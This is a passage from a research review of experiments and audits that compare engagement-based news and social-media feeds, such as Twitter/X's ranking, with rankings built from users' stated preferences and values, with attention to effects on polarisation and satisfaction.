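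Beam's automatic condition is labeled "computer-generated," which could mean that the software learned from clicks or that it used answers to a questionnaire. A questionnaire seems more likely, because a mock election gives a computer little browsing history to learn from. Either way, it is safest to treat his result as evidence about who controls the filter.

A filter built from survey answers may also be a poor substitute for one trained on behaviour. In *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues combined web-browsing records with a survey experiment because the media preferences people report may differ from the news they read. Someone who identifies as a moderate in a survey could have a browsing history full of partisan sites.

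Audits can more easily separate the effects of stated preferences from those of behaviour. Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018), in *Burst of the Filter Bubble?*, studied explicit and implicit personalisation on Google News separately. They varied a user's stated preferences or browsing behaviour and compared the news that Google offered. This method can measure how diverse the offered news is, but not what readers come to believe.

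Newer trials with human readers have mostly kept Dylko's arrangement. Bryanov, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of partisan personalization in a news portal experiment*, gave Republicans and Democrats access to a news portal for 12 days and randomly increased the share of articles from sources friendly to their party. When the portal favored their party, people used it more and had a higher opinion of it, but paid less attention to high-quality mainstream sources. In PsyPost's *Study sheds light on how online news algorithms can skew your picture*, Bryanov explains that the team simulated an algorithm using each participant's stated party preference. The filter was therefore based on what people said they preferred, but it raised engagement, as critics usually expect filters based on clicks to do.

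Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, trained a working recommender. They collected 10,801 American and 5,157 German articles about migration from mainstream outlets and from left- and right-wing alternative sites. A separate sample of people in each country rated a random selection of the articles and reported their political interest and left-right position. The software learned from these ratings which articles appealed to people of a given orientation. The main experiment had 1,306 participants in the United States and 1,786 in Germany. One version of the recommender favoured articles that suited the reader's politics, another offered a politically balanced selection, and a control group received random articles.

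In both countries, the politically tailored version made moderates' positions on issues more polarised than random articles did, but it did not increase affective polarisation. This happened even though the recommender used ratings, which are much closer to stated preferences than clicks are. However, the recommender was set up to favour one side, and a system that asked readers what mix they wanted might have had a different effect.

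The balanced version affected feelings only in Germany, where it reduced affective polarisation among moderates and increased it among people with extreme views, compared with random articles. Opposing articles may therefore draw some readers closer to the other side, as in Rossi's model, and push others away, as in Dean and Morgenstern's, at least in their feelings.

In an earlier trial with 750 participants, *Divided by the Algorithm?* by Ludwig, Grote and colleagues tested recommenders that selected articles by content and sentiment, and found only limited effects on polarisation. The designer's goal for the filter may matter more than its data or who controls it. Two experiments in *Modeling news recommender systems’ conditional effects on selective exposure* (2022) showed that a recommender can raise or lower selective exposure depending on its goal. *Understanding How News Recommender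 Systems Influence Selective Exposure*, by Seddik, Knudsen and colleagues, then tested the effects of articles' position and size on a mock news site with 744 American participants. People were more likely to choose articles that matched their attitudes when those articles appeared at the top in large boxes, and less likely when they appeared at the bottom in small ones.

### What readers chose when they could rewrite the news

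The largest of these experiments let readers control how articles were written but offered everyone the same selection of articles. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, built an app that summarised Associated Press reports in about 300 words. A language model also wrote other versions of each summary, and readers switched between them with sliders, one dimension at a time. Everyone with sliders could make the news more entertaining, more positive, more negative or less complex. Half of them could also choose a liberal or a conservative version, while the other half could instead choose "Facts Only", which removed opinion and judgemental language.

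The researchers checked that the rewrites preserved the story. About 96% of the core facts in the standard summaries also appeared in the rewritten versions, and vice versa. They also asked 1,169 people to compare pairs of articles. About 70% correctly picked out the liberal, conservative or Facts Only version, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The result would be the same if 40% of people noticed the difference and everyone else guessed, so the political slant was fairly gentle.

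For the main experiment, 3,478 Americans installed the app, about a fifth of those who had completed the recruitment survey. Nearly 1,500 received sliders. The rest each received one randomly chosen, unlabeled version for the whole study and did not know that other versions existed. For the first ten days, everyone could earn a dollar for each day they read at least three articles, and people in both groups averaged about four minutes a day.

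Readers with sliders divided their time in those ten days as follows:

| Version | Group offered political versions | Group offered Facts Only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard summary (the default) | 37% | 18% |
| Facts Only | not offered | 46% |
| Liberal | 17% | not offered |
| Conservative | 8% | not offered |
| More negative | 2% | rarely used |

Democrats spent 24% of their time in the liberal version and Republicans 25% in the conservative one. Hardly anyone used the political slider to read the other side's version. Letting readers choose the filter therefore led to some one-sided reading, as Dylko would have expected, but readers spent most of their time in versions without a political slant.

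The app never offered the same person both Facts Only and a version slanted towards their own side, so the popularity of Facts Only doesn't show that readers prefer it to a partisan version. The time people spent on Facts Only roughly equalled the time the other group spent on the two political versions plus about half the time that group spent on the standard summary. Some Facts Only readers might have chosen a partisan version if the app had offered them one. The groups also read partly different news, because some people with political sliders used the app in October and November 2024, around the presidential election, while everyone offered Facts Only used it early in 2025.

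Chopra and colleagues wrote in the September version of their paper that the "vast majority" of users wanted less opinionated news. In the November revision, they changed this to "majority" and added that Facts Only was equally popular with heavy and light news readers. The table shows shares of reading time, not numbers of users. Facts Only accounted for just under half of reading time, and Facts Only and the standard summary together accounted for 64%.

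Few people downloaded the app, though sliders made it more appealing. In a separate experiment with 5,005 people, 6.8% downloaded a version without sliders and 9.6% downloaded one with them. Political sliders and Facts Only attracted almost equal numbers.

### Match with stated wishes, satisfaction and polarisation

Chopra and colleagues compared participants' use of the sliders with the complaints about the news they had reported before the experiment. Participants who agreed one SD more strongly that the news is too opinionated spent 0.10 to 0.15 SD more time in Facts Only. Those who agreed one SD more strongly that it is too conservative spent about 0.3 SD more time in the liberal version. People who found the news too complex spent more time in the simpler version. These links are modest, but people's survey answers did predict what they did when they could act on their complaints directly.

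The researchers describe time spent in each setting as a revealed preference. In this report's terms, moving a slider to "Facts Only" is a stated preference, and continuing to read in that setting is behaviour that supports it. The app brings stated preferences and behaviour closer together, because a reader who asks for sober news and finds it dull can change the setting at once.

After ten days, readers offered Facts Only were 0.19 SD more satisfied with the news than readers with a fixed version, and readers offered political versions were 0.09 SD more satisfied. The difference between the two slider groups could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The sliders with Facts Only raised satisfaction most among people who had been dissatisfied with the news beforehand, by 0.23 to 0.34 SD.

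Much of this gain arose because many people in the comparison group received a version they disliked. Readers with sliders were more satisfied than those who received the conservative, positive, negative or entertaining version, but about as satisfied as those who received the standard summary, Facts Only or the simpler version. A publisher could apparently get most of the benefit by writing plainly for everyone, without adding sliders, which made the app seem about 0.2 SD more complex.

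Customisation did not change affective polarisation, measured with a feeling thermometer and a hypothetical donation, or people's positions on five political issues. It also had no detectable effect on scores in a quiz about stories in the app. The estimates are precise for polarisation and somewhat less precise for knowledge. These results are compatible with those of Dylko and Ludwig, whose filters changed which articles people read. In this app, Democrats and Republicans who chose opposite slants still read about the same events, in wording that many raters could not tell from the standard version. The researchers also pooled other randomised trials that had changed how much news people saw or which side it came from, and found average effects on polarisation close to zero.

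Once the payments stopped, readers without sliders spent similar amounts of time in the app whichever version they had. This was true even of the negative version, even though it left readers less satisfied and people with sliders almost never chose it. Comparing only total reading time across versions would therefore have given little reason to drop the negative one. This is consistent with Kleinberg's argument that time spent can be a poor guide to what people want.

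A real engagement-based system would have more information, since it can compare a reader's responses to hundreds of individual headlines. Chopra and colleagues had no group whose app learned from clicks or reading time, so their experiment compares having a choice with having none. Milli and colleagues' Twitter study provides the comparison with a feed trained on engagement.

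## The Twitter audit that compared three ways of ranking

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with one built from the same users' stated preferences, a comparison that none of the news-site experiments made. They ran the study in February 2023, before Twitter was renamed X, and published the final version in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025. For each participant, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-based timeline and the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They asked the participant about every tweet, then used the answers to assemble a third timeline from the tweets the participant most wanted. The comparison therefore used the same people and the same set of tweets, but no participant ever scrolled through the third timeline.

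### Who took part and what they answered

The researchers recruited participants through CloudResearch Connect, a website where people take part in paid studies. They had to be adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the top of their engagement timeline and covered the page meanwhile so they couldn't read the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers requested the chronological timeline from Twitter's data service. They left out advertisements and private tweets.

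The survey then showed participants the tweets from both timelines, shuffled together. For every tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how strongly they felt each emotion themselves. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated it on a scale from far left to far right, judged whether it attacked the opposing side, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. Finally, participants answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter.

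The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part once in each of four waves, and 806 people completed a total of 1,730 surveys that passed the attention checks. More than half of them took part in more than one wave.

Milli and colleagues pre-registered the study, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They departed from the plan in small ways. They stopped at about 1,700 pairs of timelines instead of 2,000 because the money ran out, and a mistake in the answer options forced them to reduce the question about hostility to yes or no. All the statistically significant results among the 26 planned outcomes remained significant after a correction for testing so many at once. The stated-preference timeline came from an exploratory analysis that was not in the plan, so its results need more caution.

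### About as much politics, but angrier

Twitter's engagement timeline showed people about as many political tweets as the chronological timeline did, but its tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the opposing side, each by 0.24 SD. Their authors also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD across all tweets and 0.75 SD among political ones. After reading these tweets, people felt worse about the opposing side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (+0.08 SD).

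The standard deviation here measures how much users' average scores differ in the chronological timeline, so the effects are easier to picture as percentages. The algorithm raised the share of all tweets that attacked the other side from 8.5% to 11.6%. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people view about 30 tweets in a session. If the difference holds beyond the first ten tweets, the algorithm adds roughly one hostile tweet per session. Among political tweets alone, it raised the share expressing any anger from 52% to 62%.

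The researchers hypothesized that readers would feel happier and less angry with the engagement timeline, because platforms test their algorithms to see which ones bring people back. Readers did feel a little happier (+0.12 SD), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Nearly 25,000 of the tweets were also labelled by GPT-4, which is a useful check because readers may misjudge an author's mood or see hostility where there is none. The results for partisanship and hostility were similar, and the increase in anger among political tweets was even larger, at about 1.5 SD. GPT-4 was given only the text, without images or links.

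The algorithm did not confine people to political tweets from their own side. For left-leaning users, the share of political tweets that leaned right doubled, from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning users, the share that leaned left stayed at 21%. More contact with the other side thus came with worse feelings about it. This is closer to Dean and Morgenstern's model, where unwelcome content repels people, than to Rossi's. The match is loose because the audit did not separate the effect of seeing opponents' tweets from that of seeing angry ones.

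### What users thought of the selection

Participants rated the engagement timeline's tweets only 0.06 SD higher than the chronological timeline's. They wanted 65% of the engagement timeline's tweets and 63% of the chronological timeline's, and rejected 13% of each. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement timeline, which suggests that time spent is a poor guide to what people want.

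For political tweets the order reversed, and users rated the engagement selection 0.18 SD lower than the chronological timeline. They still wanted 56% of the political tweets the algorithm chose, but they rejected 22%, compared with 16% in the chronological timeline.

This gap is the audit's best evidence that engagement and stated wishes differ, and it comes from the pre-registered part of the study. The gap doesn't show why they differ. Kleinberg's impulsive system 1 would produce it, but so would people replying to tweets to argue with them, or reporting more respectable tastes than they have.

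### A timeline built from the answers

To build the third timeline, Milli and colleagues gave each tweet a score of 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". When a tweet quoted or replied to another, they averaged the two scores. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the stated-preference timeline, and the researchers broke ties at random.

The researchers describe the pool as about twenty tweets, but an average of 2.35 appeared in both timelines, so it held closer to eighteen different tweets. People said yes to almost two-thirds of tweets, so the average participant had about eleven approved tweets for ten places. For many users, then, the procedure mostly removed tweets they didn't want and had little scope to pick out favourites.

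The table gives each timeline's difference from the chronological one, in SD. The last column belongs to a variant that penalises hostile tweets.

| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 | +0.21 | −0.28 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
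| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feeling towards the out-group | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader's feeling towards own side | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The result in the bottom row is almost guaranteed, because the same answers were used to select the tweets. The happiness row has a milder version of this problem, because people rated how a tweet made them feel moments before saying whether they wanted more like it.

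Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger, partisanship and hostility that the engagement algorithm had added. The resulting timeline still scored slightly above the chronological one on all three, probably because the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of the tweets in the pool. Ten tweets drawn at random from the pool would score roughly midway between the two original timelines, at about +0.24 SD for anger and +0.12 SD for both partisanship and hostility. The stated-preference timeline scored clearly lower than that.

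The stated-preference timeline did no better than a random draw on feelings towards the out-group, scoring −0.10 SD against a midpoint of about −0.09. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the engagement and stated-preference timelines in how readers felt about either side. A timeline can therefore contain much less anger and still leave readers feeling about as cold towards their opponents.

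### Which hostile tweets disappeared

The measure of hostility counts left-leaning tweets that attack the right and right-leaning tweets that attack the left, so it includes attacks on the reader's own side as well as on the other side. Users mostly rejected attacks on their own side. Attacks on the reader's out-group made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement timeline and 33% in the stated-preference timeline, so nearly all of the fall in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

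Similarly, the stated-preference timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's out-group. Of the three timelines, it had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest share from the other side.

The opinion models imply this result when people judge items one at a time and ask for what they agree with. The result also shows why a single score for hostility can mislead. A platform that tracked only total hostility would record an improvement, even though its users would be reading just as many attacks on their opponents and fewer replies from the other side.

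Political groups may be a special case. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Few people are ashamed to prefer their own party, whereas many would be ashamed to say in a survey that they prefer their own race.

### A penalty that only breaks ties

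Milli and colleagues then tried a small change. They subtracted half a point from any tweet that the participant had marked as hostile to the opposing side, whichever side that was. This gives the following order:

1. Wanted, not hostile (1)
2. Wanted, hostile (0.5)
3. Indifferent, not hostile (0)
4. Indifferent, hostile (−0.5)
5. Unwanted, not hostile (−1)
6. Unwanted, hostile (−1.5)

The penalty for hostility affects only the order of tweets that the user rated equally. A hostile tweet that the user wants still ranks above a polite one they are indifferent to, so the timeline satisfies stated preferences as well as it did without the penalty.

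Suppose a user approves of thirteen tweets, four of them hostile. Random tie-breaking drops three tweets and keeps about three of the hostile ones on average. With the penalty, all three dropped tweets are hostile, so only one hostile tweet remains. If the user had approved of exactly ten tweets, all ten would appear either way.

With this variant, attacks on the reader's out-group fell from 33% of political tweets to 17%. Anger, partisanship and hostility dropped below their levels in the chronological timeline, and readers felt very slightly better about the out-group than they did after reading that timeline. Milli and colleagues add that the variant avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side.

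The audit does not show that people insist on reading attacks on their opponents. Many users had enough other tweets they wanted to see, and the plain version kept the attacks partly because it chose at random. A real platform would have far more tweets to choose from, so it could replace more of the attacks.

The researchers, however, chose the penalty without asking participants whether they wanted fewer attacks on the other party, so it isn't a stated preference. A platform would be making a similar choice if it added a rule against insults to an engagement formula. The researchers tried the penalty after seeing what the plain version had done, and they used each reader's own judgement of which tweets were hostile. A platform would need software to make that judgement, and users might dispute it.

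### How fair was the contest?

Twitter's algorithm chose from a vast supply of tweets and had to predict how each user would react. The stated-preference timeline ranked only about eighteen tweets, using the user's actual answer about each one. A platform ranking by stated preferences would have to predict most of those answers, largely from behaviour, so the audit overstates how accurately such a feed could follow people's wishes at scale.

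The small pool could have distorted the political result in either direction. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil tweets from the other side, which may have been scarce because half the pool was chosen by engagement. With thousands of candidates, a system could look for those tweets, but it could also find ten agreeable partisan tweets for every user and remove the other side. The audit's results don't show which would happen.

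The question was about "tweets like" a given author's tweet, so a "no" might refer to the author, the topic, the tone or the politics. It was also about single tweets, and someone who rejects each opposing tweet might still object to a feed with none.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a much smaller study, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together an ideal news feed for an invented person. Participants prioritised accuracy and diversity, and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. But the researchers had deliberately excluded people whose stated and revealed preferences agreed, and people may be more high-minded when choosing for a stranger than for themselves. The study suggests that the answer depends on whether people judge a post or a whole feed, though it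 is too small to settle the matter.

The comparison between the engagement and chronological timelines is more reliable, though like any comparison with a chronological feed, it is not a pure test of preferences. The typical tweet in the engagement timeline was 15 hours old and had 744 likes, compared with an hour and a half and 39 likes in the chronological one. Links were about a quarter as common in the engagement timeline, and fewer of the tweets came from accounts the reader followed. News organisations lost the most space, probably because they post so often that they take up much of a timeline sorted by time.

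The sample was young and leaned left. About 77% of participants said they were on the left or leaned left, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. Just over half were under 35, compared with a third in that survey. Feelings towards the out-group worsened among both left- and right-leaning users, which gives some reassurance that the sample's political lean doesn't explain that result. But only 188 participants leaned right, so the averages for the stated-preference timeline mostly reflect what left-leaning users wanted.

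The audit also covered only a few days for each user. It measured reactions straight after each tweet and can't show whether they lasted; longer field experiments have looked for lasting effects on attitudes. It also couldn't record how writers would adapt to a different ranking. If people have learned to write tweets that the algorithm favours, the chronological timeline already reflects some of the algorithm's influence, and the measured differences between the two understate its effect. A feed that rewarded stated approval would give writers other incentives, perhaps to flatter their own side.

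### The part Elon Musk's account played

Musk had bought Twitter less than four months before the audit. His tweets appeared 151 times in participants' chronological timelines and 1,387 times in their engagement timelines, where they made up about 8% of all tweets. The news site Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had installed code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of what looks like engagement-based ranking resulted from the owner's decision rather than users' behaviour.

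Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the audit's data to find out which accounts had gained reach. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones to correct the political imbalance, then counted how many participants saw each account in each timeline. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the engagement timeline and left-leaning accounts reached fewer, among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

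The advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once the researchers controlled for how accounts behaved and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted them. Accounts he had replied to or retweeted reached about 1.5 more of the 376 participants than similar accounts he had not. Accounts that stirred up conflict also gained reach. Those that posted a lot about politics lost reach, which fits the finding that the algorithm showed people angrier political tweets but not more of them. These are correlations across accounts, and the model explains only about a quarter of the variation, so they do not prove that Musk's attention or the conflict caused the gains.

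The reanalysis affects how to read the stated-preference result. Most participants leaned left, and the engagement timeline had doubled their supply of right-leaning tweets. When they rejected some of those tweets, they may partly have been reacting to provocative accounts that Twitter had promoted. That can't be the whole explanation, because under stated-preference ranking their side's share of political tweets was also higher than in the chronological timeline. Still, the result might have been different if the pool had included calmer conservatives.

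Efstratiou and colleagues also confirm that the chronological timeline sorted people by politics more than the other timeline did. Participants who saw the same accounts there were more likely to be on the same political side. People favoured their own side when choosing whom to follow, as they did when answering the survey.

### Signs from later versions of X

A later audit suggests that the engagement findings hold beyond February 2023. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the November 2024 presidential election. A language model operated each account as one of 14 invented people based on census data and a political typology. It read each post, then liked it, followed the author, opened the replies or moved on. X's "For You" feed again carried more toxic and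 polarising posts than the chronological "Following" feed.

Unlike the algorithm audited in 2023, the later one increased the amount of political content. It also reduced left-leaning posts for right-leaning accounts, whereas right-leaning users in the earlier audit saw the same share of these posts in both timelines. These differences may come from changes to the algorithm, the election or the use of artificial users. A language model playing a conservative may avoid left-wing posts more consistently than a real conservative does.

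Morosini and colleagues had no human users to ask what they wanted, and Efstratiou and colleagues did not rebuild the stated-preference timeline. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by comparing 715 users' feeds with the values those users profess. Studies from two periods, using two quite different methods, now provide evidence that engagement ranking favours angry, divisive posts on this platform, but the evidence on what ranking by stated preferences would do instead still comes from one exploratory re-sorting of about eighteen tweets per person.

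## Studies that set feeds beside users' declared wishes and values

Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see particular tweets. Other researchers have asked different questions and compared the answers with a feed or with people's behaviour. Epstein and colleagues surveyed X users about their general values. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, had Facebook users rate posts in their own feeds. Kim and colleagues asked young adults to divide ten coins among news posts.

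These answers measure different things. Someone can value tradition without wanting to read about it, so a feed that clashes with a person's values may still contain posts they would ask for. The three teams' results show how far engagement departs from what people say they want or value. But none of the teams ranked a working feed by these answers, so the results give only indirect evidence about what a feed built on stated preferences would do.

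### Nineteen values and two feeds

In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds. Participants also answered a questionnaire covering 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition and societal security. The researchers used a language model trained on human ratings to classify which of those values each post expressed.

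The researchers then estimated whether expressing a given value made a post from an account the user followed more or less likely to reach the For You feed. The likelihood rose most for posts about security, tradition and obeying rules, and fell for posts about caring, dependability and concern for humanity.

The researchers compared this pattern with each user's values using a rank correlation, which is +1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. Users' values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, with no difference between the parties, but at −0.150 with the values that the algorithm promoted. People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, while X's ranking slightly favoured posts that matched them less well.

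| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted, in a repeat study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts the user liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, and in the repeat study it disappeared for Republicans. Democrats' feeds did not necessarily conflict with their values overall, because the algorithm chose from a pool of posts that fit those values fairly well. Users underestimated the mismatch. Republicans believed that X promoted values somewhat like their own (0.162), and Democrats saw almost no relation between the values X promoted and their own (0.031).

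### Do replies explain the mismatch?

Epstein and colleagues propose a loop in which a user replies to a post to argue with it, X treats the reply as a strong sign of interest and shows similar posts, and the user argues with those too. The bottom three rows of the table support the first step. People liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that clashed slightly with their values. The university's own article, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the finding when it reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found a clash only in Democrats' replies, and most reactions were likes and reposts.

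Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, so they can explain the mismatch only if X counts them heavily. In code Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that maximum, replies would supply about two-thirds of the average post's score if the predictions matched how often people replied and every other reaction counted the same as a like. Under the same assumptions, replies would supply about two-fifths at ten to one, the ratio in X's August 2026 figures.

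Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, backed this part of the account after the study came out. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, or posts meant to make them angry. He added that X had since given extra weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an "order of magnitude". Bier had inside knowledge of the system, but he gave no data that would let others check the size of the change.

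The rest of the loop is conjecture. The researchers recorded reactions for 24 hours after collecting the feeds, so those reactions cannot have shaped the ranking they measured. They had value labels for only 961 reactions, from 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, there would be about 65, so the −0.070 figure for Democrats is probably based on a few dozen replies.

The gap between the parties may also have a simpler cause. The paper describes a single estimate of how much X promotes each value. If the same estimates apply to everyone, Democrats would score lower whenever X promoted themes such as tradition and security to all users, even if Democrats' arguments had no effect on the ranking. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might engage more often with posts they dislike, but he declined to choose between the two explanations. According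 to the paper, the mechanism still needs a causal test.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have tried ranking posts by the values people say they hold, which would reduce the mismatch by design. Epstein warned in the same interview that this approach could also produce "value echo chambers".

### A model of snap choices

Most reactions to a feed take very little effort, and Agan and colleagues ask what an algorithm learns from them. They theorise that people favour their own group more when they choose quickly than when they stop to think. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they treat the considered choice as the person's preference, but they accept that nobody can observe a "true" preference directly.

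In their model, u is what a post is worth to the user. The variable g is 1 if the author belongs to the user's out-group and 0 if not, and b is the strength of the automatic bias, which is larger for quick choices:

chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−u × (1 − b × g)))

Suppose two posts are each worth 1 to the user, and b is 0.2 for slow choices and 0.6 for fast ones. The user clicks on the own-group post 73% of the time. She clicks on the out-group post 69% of the time when she chooses slowly and 60% when she chooses fast. An algorithm that ranked by her fast clicks would treat the out-group post as if it were worth only 0.4. (The formula works only for posts with a positive value. If u is negative, the bias makes a click on an out-group post more likely, which is the opposite of what the theory needs.)

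Prediction can then enlarge the bias. An algorithm can't measure a new post's appeal in advance, so it uses the average click rate of similar posts. Averaging reduces the variation among individual posts but keeps the difference between groups. Agan and colleagues simulate a gap of one percentage point between the click rates of own-group and out-group posts. With the spreads they use, a randomly chosen own-group post has a higher actual click rate than a randomly chosen out-group post about 56% of the time, but a higher predicted rate about 76% of the time. A ranking based on these predictions would therefore favour own-group posts much more consistently than the clicks did. Because the algorithm pools data from many people, it can also pass one user's bias on to another.

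### Choosing films against the clock

To test whether hurry matters, Agan and colleagues asked 981 Americans to choose four films from 42 that strangers had recommended. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned them names that suggest a race and gender, so any effect of the name could not come from the film itself. A recommender counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, while the others had fifteen minutes and a calmer clock. Rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average and the others 5.7, so the time pressure seems to have made people hurry without most of them running out of time.

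When rushed, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender was from their own group. When not rushed, the difference was about 1 point (1.4 in the paper's text and 0.9 in its regression table). A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not find the same pattern. The difference was 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 when they were not, and either could be due to chance.

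The researchers next trained one algorithm on rushed choices and another on unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same set of people. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the rest, and the other algorithm ranked them 1 place above. In the second, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 places, respectively.

Agan and colleagues take the second experiment as evidence that an algorithm can bring out a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. They may be right about own-group favouritism in general, but the experiment is weak evidence for the effect of hurry, because the men in it showed slightly less favouritism when rushed. They also trained only one algorithm on each set of choices, so the results don't show how much the rankings would have varied with a new group of participants.

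A third experiment tested how a biased ranking affects people's choices. In it, 757 white men did the rushed version of the task, with the films either in random order or in the order chosen by an algorithm trained on rushed choices. Favouritism was under 1 point with the random order and about 3.5 points higher with the algorithm's order. People start at the top of a list and rarely reach the bottom, so the men chose more own-group recommendations partly because they saw more of them. On a platform, those choices would then become training data.

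Agan (2025) registered a larger repeat of the task as a trial under the earlier paper's title, *Automating Automaticity*. The trial was to have two experiments with 1,600 white men each, one with a five-minute rush and one with a one-minute rush. Each could reliably detect a 2.1-point extra effect of hurry, the same size as in the first experiment. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

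### Facebook's feed and its friend suggestions

Agan and colleagues compared two of Facebook's rankings. News Feed learns from quick reactions to posts. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from users' decisions about whom to add. In a survey of 300 people, users described adding a friend as more deliberate than reacting to a post, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined measure.

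Between March and October 2020, 662 US users shared their screens with an interviewer and went through the first 60 posts in their feeds. They rated each post by a person rather than a company from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewer noted each author's apparent race.

News Feed partly followed these wishes. Posts that a user rated one SD higher appeared about 1.7 places higher. But among posts with the same rating, those by authors of the user's own race appeared about 1.2 places higher than those by other authors, the same difference in position as for a rating 0.7 SD higher. The friend suggestions showed no such favouritism, and the data were precise enough to rule out an own-group advantage of more than 0.19 places.

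The team repeated the audit with about 200 people in India, using religion instead of race. Hindu and Muslim users saw posts by friends of their own religion 1.1 places higher than equally wanted posts by others, but those posts were not significantly more likely to reach the top ten. The audit again detected no bias in friend suggestions, although the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

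The contrast between the two rankings fits the theory but tests it only loosely, because the systems rank different things and differ in more than how hurried their users are. The interviewers also asked participants how familiar each suggested friend was, not which ones they wanted. That half of the audit therefore compares the ranking with familiarity rather than with a stated preference.

In a smaller comparison of wishes with behaviour, people of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in their feeds, and 59.9% of the last ten posts they had reacted to. The theory predicts this order. However, the last figure comes from only 102 people, and in the audit's main data, people of the user's own race wrote 60% of all personal posts. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in which posts each percentage includes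 in its total, such as posts from companies.

### Did people flatter themselves?

Users may have overstated their interest in posts by friends of other races to seem open-minded. News Feed would then look biased even if it matched their real wishes.

Agan and colleagues make three replies. They did not tell participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. Participants who wanted to hide a preference would also have had to keep track of their ratings for each group over 60 posts. And if people gave flattering answers, the same problem should have appeared in the audit of friend suggestions.

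The argument from friend suggestions doesn't work. Saying how well you know someone reveals little about how open-minded you are, so people had little reason to distort those answers. The team would have found the same pattern if people had answered honestly about familiarity but given answers about posts that made them look open-minded.

The point about the tally is stronger, though not decisive, because participants could have been a little generous to each out-group friend as they went through the posts, particularly with an interviewer watching. But the ratings for the two groups were almost identical, with 25.1% of own-group posts and 24.9% of out-group posts in the top quarter. Politeness could explain this only if it cancelled a real preference almost exactly.

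Survey answers also depend on whether people are asked what they actually want or what they would ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on each. Someone might actually want a sensational opinion piece but ideally want even-handed reporting. People were more likely to choose items that matched their actual wants, and enjoyed them more, but recommendations that matched their ideals left them feeling better off and more inclined to use the service again. Answers that sound high-minded may therefore be a fair guide to what people will later be glad to have read.

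### One minute to react, ten coins to divide

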